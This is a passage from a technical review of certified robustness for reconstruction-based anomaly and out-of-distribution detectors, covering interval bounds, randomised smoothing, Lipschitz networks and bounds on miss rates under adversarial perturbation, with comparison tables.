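Interval bound propagation (IBP) can also bound the reconstruction error, but it treats an input and its reconstruction as if they varied independently. Suppose the reconstruction is h(x) = 0.9x and x lies between 9 and 11. IBP puts h(x) between 8.1 and 9.9. Subtracting the two ranges puts x − h(x) between −0.9 and 2.9, which includes zero, so IBP cannot rule out a perfect reconstruction. The actual difference is 0.1x, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Methods that propagate linear expressions can subtract before they compute the range, so they get the exact range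 here.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes IBP as the fastest and loosest of the main methods. α-CROWN, which tunes linear bounds by gradient descent, is slower but gives the tightest bounds of the methods compared. The paper applies such bounds to a decoder, starting from a range of received signals.

*Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (2022) describes its method as the first formal verification of autoencoders. The autoencoder repairs signals that may contain spikes, and the method checks whether the repaired signal stays within a set range of the true one. The paper leaves VAEs to future work. Both papers certify the network's output, so neither certifies an OOD alarm.

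### Smoothing the score

Randomised smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for it. An anomaly detector can apply the method by scoring many noisy copies of the input and raising an alarm if their median score exceeds t.

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this kind. If the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, then for every x′ within r of x, the median score at x′ is at least the Φ(−r/σ) quantile of the noisy scores at x. At r = σ/2 this is the 31st percentile. If 31% or fewer of the noisy copies of x score at or below t, no change shorter than σ/2 can stop the alarm. The bound also holds when the score itself is random, so it covers a VAE that samples its codes. With 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius it can certify is about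 2.5σ.

The noise limits this approach. In a 28 × 28 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 7, more than the reconstruction error of 6 in the example above. The builder also has to recalibrate the threshold, since noise changes the scores of familiar inputs.

The same bound could certify ROSS, the detector by Stoica and colleagues. ROSS adds a bonus for stable scores once the median score reaches a level that 95% of familiar inputs reach. If the builder also uses that level as the alarm threshold, the bonus cannot change any decision, so alarms depend only on the median.

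### Certified alarms so far

Certified alarms based on reconstruction error do exist, though for other networks than VAEs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, certify Kitsune, an intrusion detector that flags network traffic when a group of autoencoders reconstructs it badly. They compared several methods on 1,000 samples from a dataset that includes attacks by the Mirai malware:

| Method | Mean certified radius | Time |
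|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP (linear bounds) | 0.28 | 194 seconds |
| α-CROWN | 0.30 | 14,122 seconds |
| Ordinary randomised smoothing | 0.20 | 13 seconds |
| BARS | 0.42 | 20 seconds |

BARS is a smoothing method that adapts the noise to each traffic feature. Its radius is an average over features, so some features may have much less protection. The advantage also depends on BARS using an approximation to the Gaussian distribution function to shape its noise. With the exact function, the mean radius was 0.16.

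The certified Kitsune samples were benign, so these radii protect against attacks that induce false alarms but not against evasion. The design of the detector mattered more than the choice of method. A version with two autoencoders had a mean radius of 4.6, compared with 0.5 for a version with 32, at nearly the same detection performance. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues) later extended certificates for traffic analysis to attackers who insert dummy packets as well as padding and delaying existing ones.

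*Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) certifies a detector that also protects against evasion. The detector adds noise to a photograph of a product, removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on flawless products, and scores how much the result differs from the original. Denoising tends to remove both the defect and the attacker's change, so the difference stays large. On the MVTec AD benchmark, attacks that changed pixel values by at most 2/255 reduced the average AUROC of five undefended detectors to 0.023 or less. The diffusion-based detector's average AUROC fell from 0.939 to 0.811.

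Its certified AUROC varies widely between products. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.2, it was 0.982 for grids, 0.917 for toothbrushes, 0.667 for wood and 0.124 for bottles. Even without an attack, that much noise lowered the AUROC for bottles to 0.665. With half the noise, the certified AUROC for bottles was 0.920 at a radius of 0.1, but there was no guarantee at 0.2.

The printed theorem wrongly infers that the *mean* noisy score is above the threshold whenever most noisy copies score above it. If 60% of the copies score 1.1 and the rest score 0, most exceed a threshold of 1, but the mean is 0.66. The smoothing argument does support the same radius for the median score.

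*Fortifying Time Series* applies median smoothing to sliding windows of sensor readings and other time series. It converts the Euclidean radius into one for dynamic time warping, a distance that allows small shifts and stretches in time. The converted radius is zero if a series varies too much within the allowed shift. Between 11% and nearly 100% of windows had a positive radius, depending on the dataset and the scoring network. These certificates cover both evasion and induced false alarms.

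*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello et al., 2023) trains a network to estimate an input's distance from the edge of the familiar region, instead of reconstructing the input. The training data are familiar inputs and artificial negatives. The network's Lipschitz constant is 1 by design, so the certified radius is the gap between the score and the threshold, even if the network has learned the distance badly. A certified AUROC takes no more computation than an ordinary one, because a perturbation of size ε shifts each score by at most ε.

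The same shortcut works for a VAE with a known L if the builder subtracts (1 + L)ε from each anomaly's score. Barrett and colleagues provided the constrained networks this requires but did not use them to certify an OOD alarm.

### Bounding the miss rate under attack

As with certified classifiers, counting the certified anomalies in a sample bounds the miss rate under attack. For a VAE with a known L, the count needs only the ordinary scores. A change of up to ε lowers a score by at most (1 + L)ε, so an anomaly that originally scores above t + (1 + L)ε cannot escape. Therefore

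miss rate under attack ≤ P_out(s(x) ≤ t + (1 + L)ε)

The right-hand side is the ordinary FNR at a higher threshold, so the binomial bound applies to it. The builder fixes t, L and ε, then counts how many held-out anomalies score at or below that higher threshold. If 20 of 1,000 do, the miss rate under attack is at most 2.9% with 95% confidence. The detector still uses t, so its false-alarm rate on unaltered familiar inputs stays the same.

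With t = 2 and ε = 0.1, the raised cut-off is 2.4 for L = 3, 4.6 for L = 25 and 12.1 for L = 100. For L = 1,000 it is 102.1, which no 28 × 28 image can reach, so the bound is useless.

To also limit false alarms under attack, the builder can calibrate a threshold on unaltered familiar inputs and raise it by (1 + L)ε. Detection under attack is then guaranteed only for anomalies that score more than 2(1 + L)ε above the original threshold. With an original threshold of 2, L = 25 and ε = 0.05, the detector uses t = 3.3, and the guarantee covers anomalies that score above 4.6.

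*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) also generalises from a sample of certified examples, but for random changes and with Hoeffding's inequality. If 980 of 1,000 anomalies are certified, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 6.3% on the miss rate, which is much looser than the binomial bound. With smoothing, the builder calculates the bound from the number of anomalies that fail to get a certificate, then adds the failure probability of a single certificate, for example 0.1 percentage points.

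When exact certificates take too much computation, a test that needs less can replace them. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) tunes such a test on a calibration set so that the average rate of wrong approvals is at most α. The guarantee holds for every allowed change to the input, and only the unaltered inputs need to be exchangeable with the calibration set. Bounding misses this way would require a calibration set of anomalies.

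The table compares the miss-rate bound under attack with the other guarantees:

| Detector | Error bounded | Over what | Premises | Data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal VAE detector | False alarms | New familiar inputs, on average over calibration sets or with stated confidence for one set | Exchangeable inputs for the average; independent draws for the confidence statement | Held-out familiar inputs: for a 5% limit, at least 19 for the average or 59 for 95% confidence | One reconstruction per input |
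| VAE detector under margin assumptions | Misses | Every P_out that keeps a required distance from the decoder's outputs or stored familiar inputs | The gap exists, and the builder has a proven bound on the decoder | Familiar inputs, which cannot confirm the gap | Proving a tight bound on the decoder |
| Threshold set from anomaly samples | Misses | New anomalies from the sampled distribution | Independent draws from an unchanged P_out | At least 59 anomalies for a 5% limit with 95% confidence | Collecting and labelling anomalies |
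| VAE detector with known L and anomaly samples | Misses under attack | The sampled distribution, with each anomaly changed by up to ε | As above, plus a proven bound on L | As above | Constrained training and worse reconstruction |
| Certified classifier | Misses caused by changes to a given OOD image | Every change to that image up to ε | No premise about P_out; the image's certified bound must clear the threshold | Usually a large training set of other images | Special training, or thousands of runs per image for smoothing |
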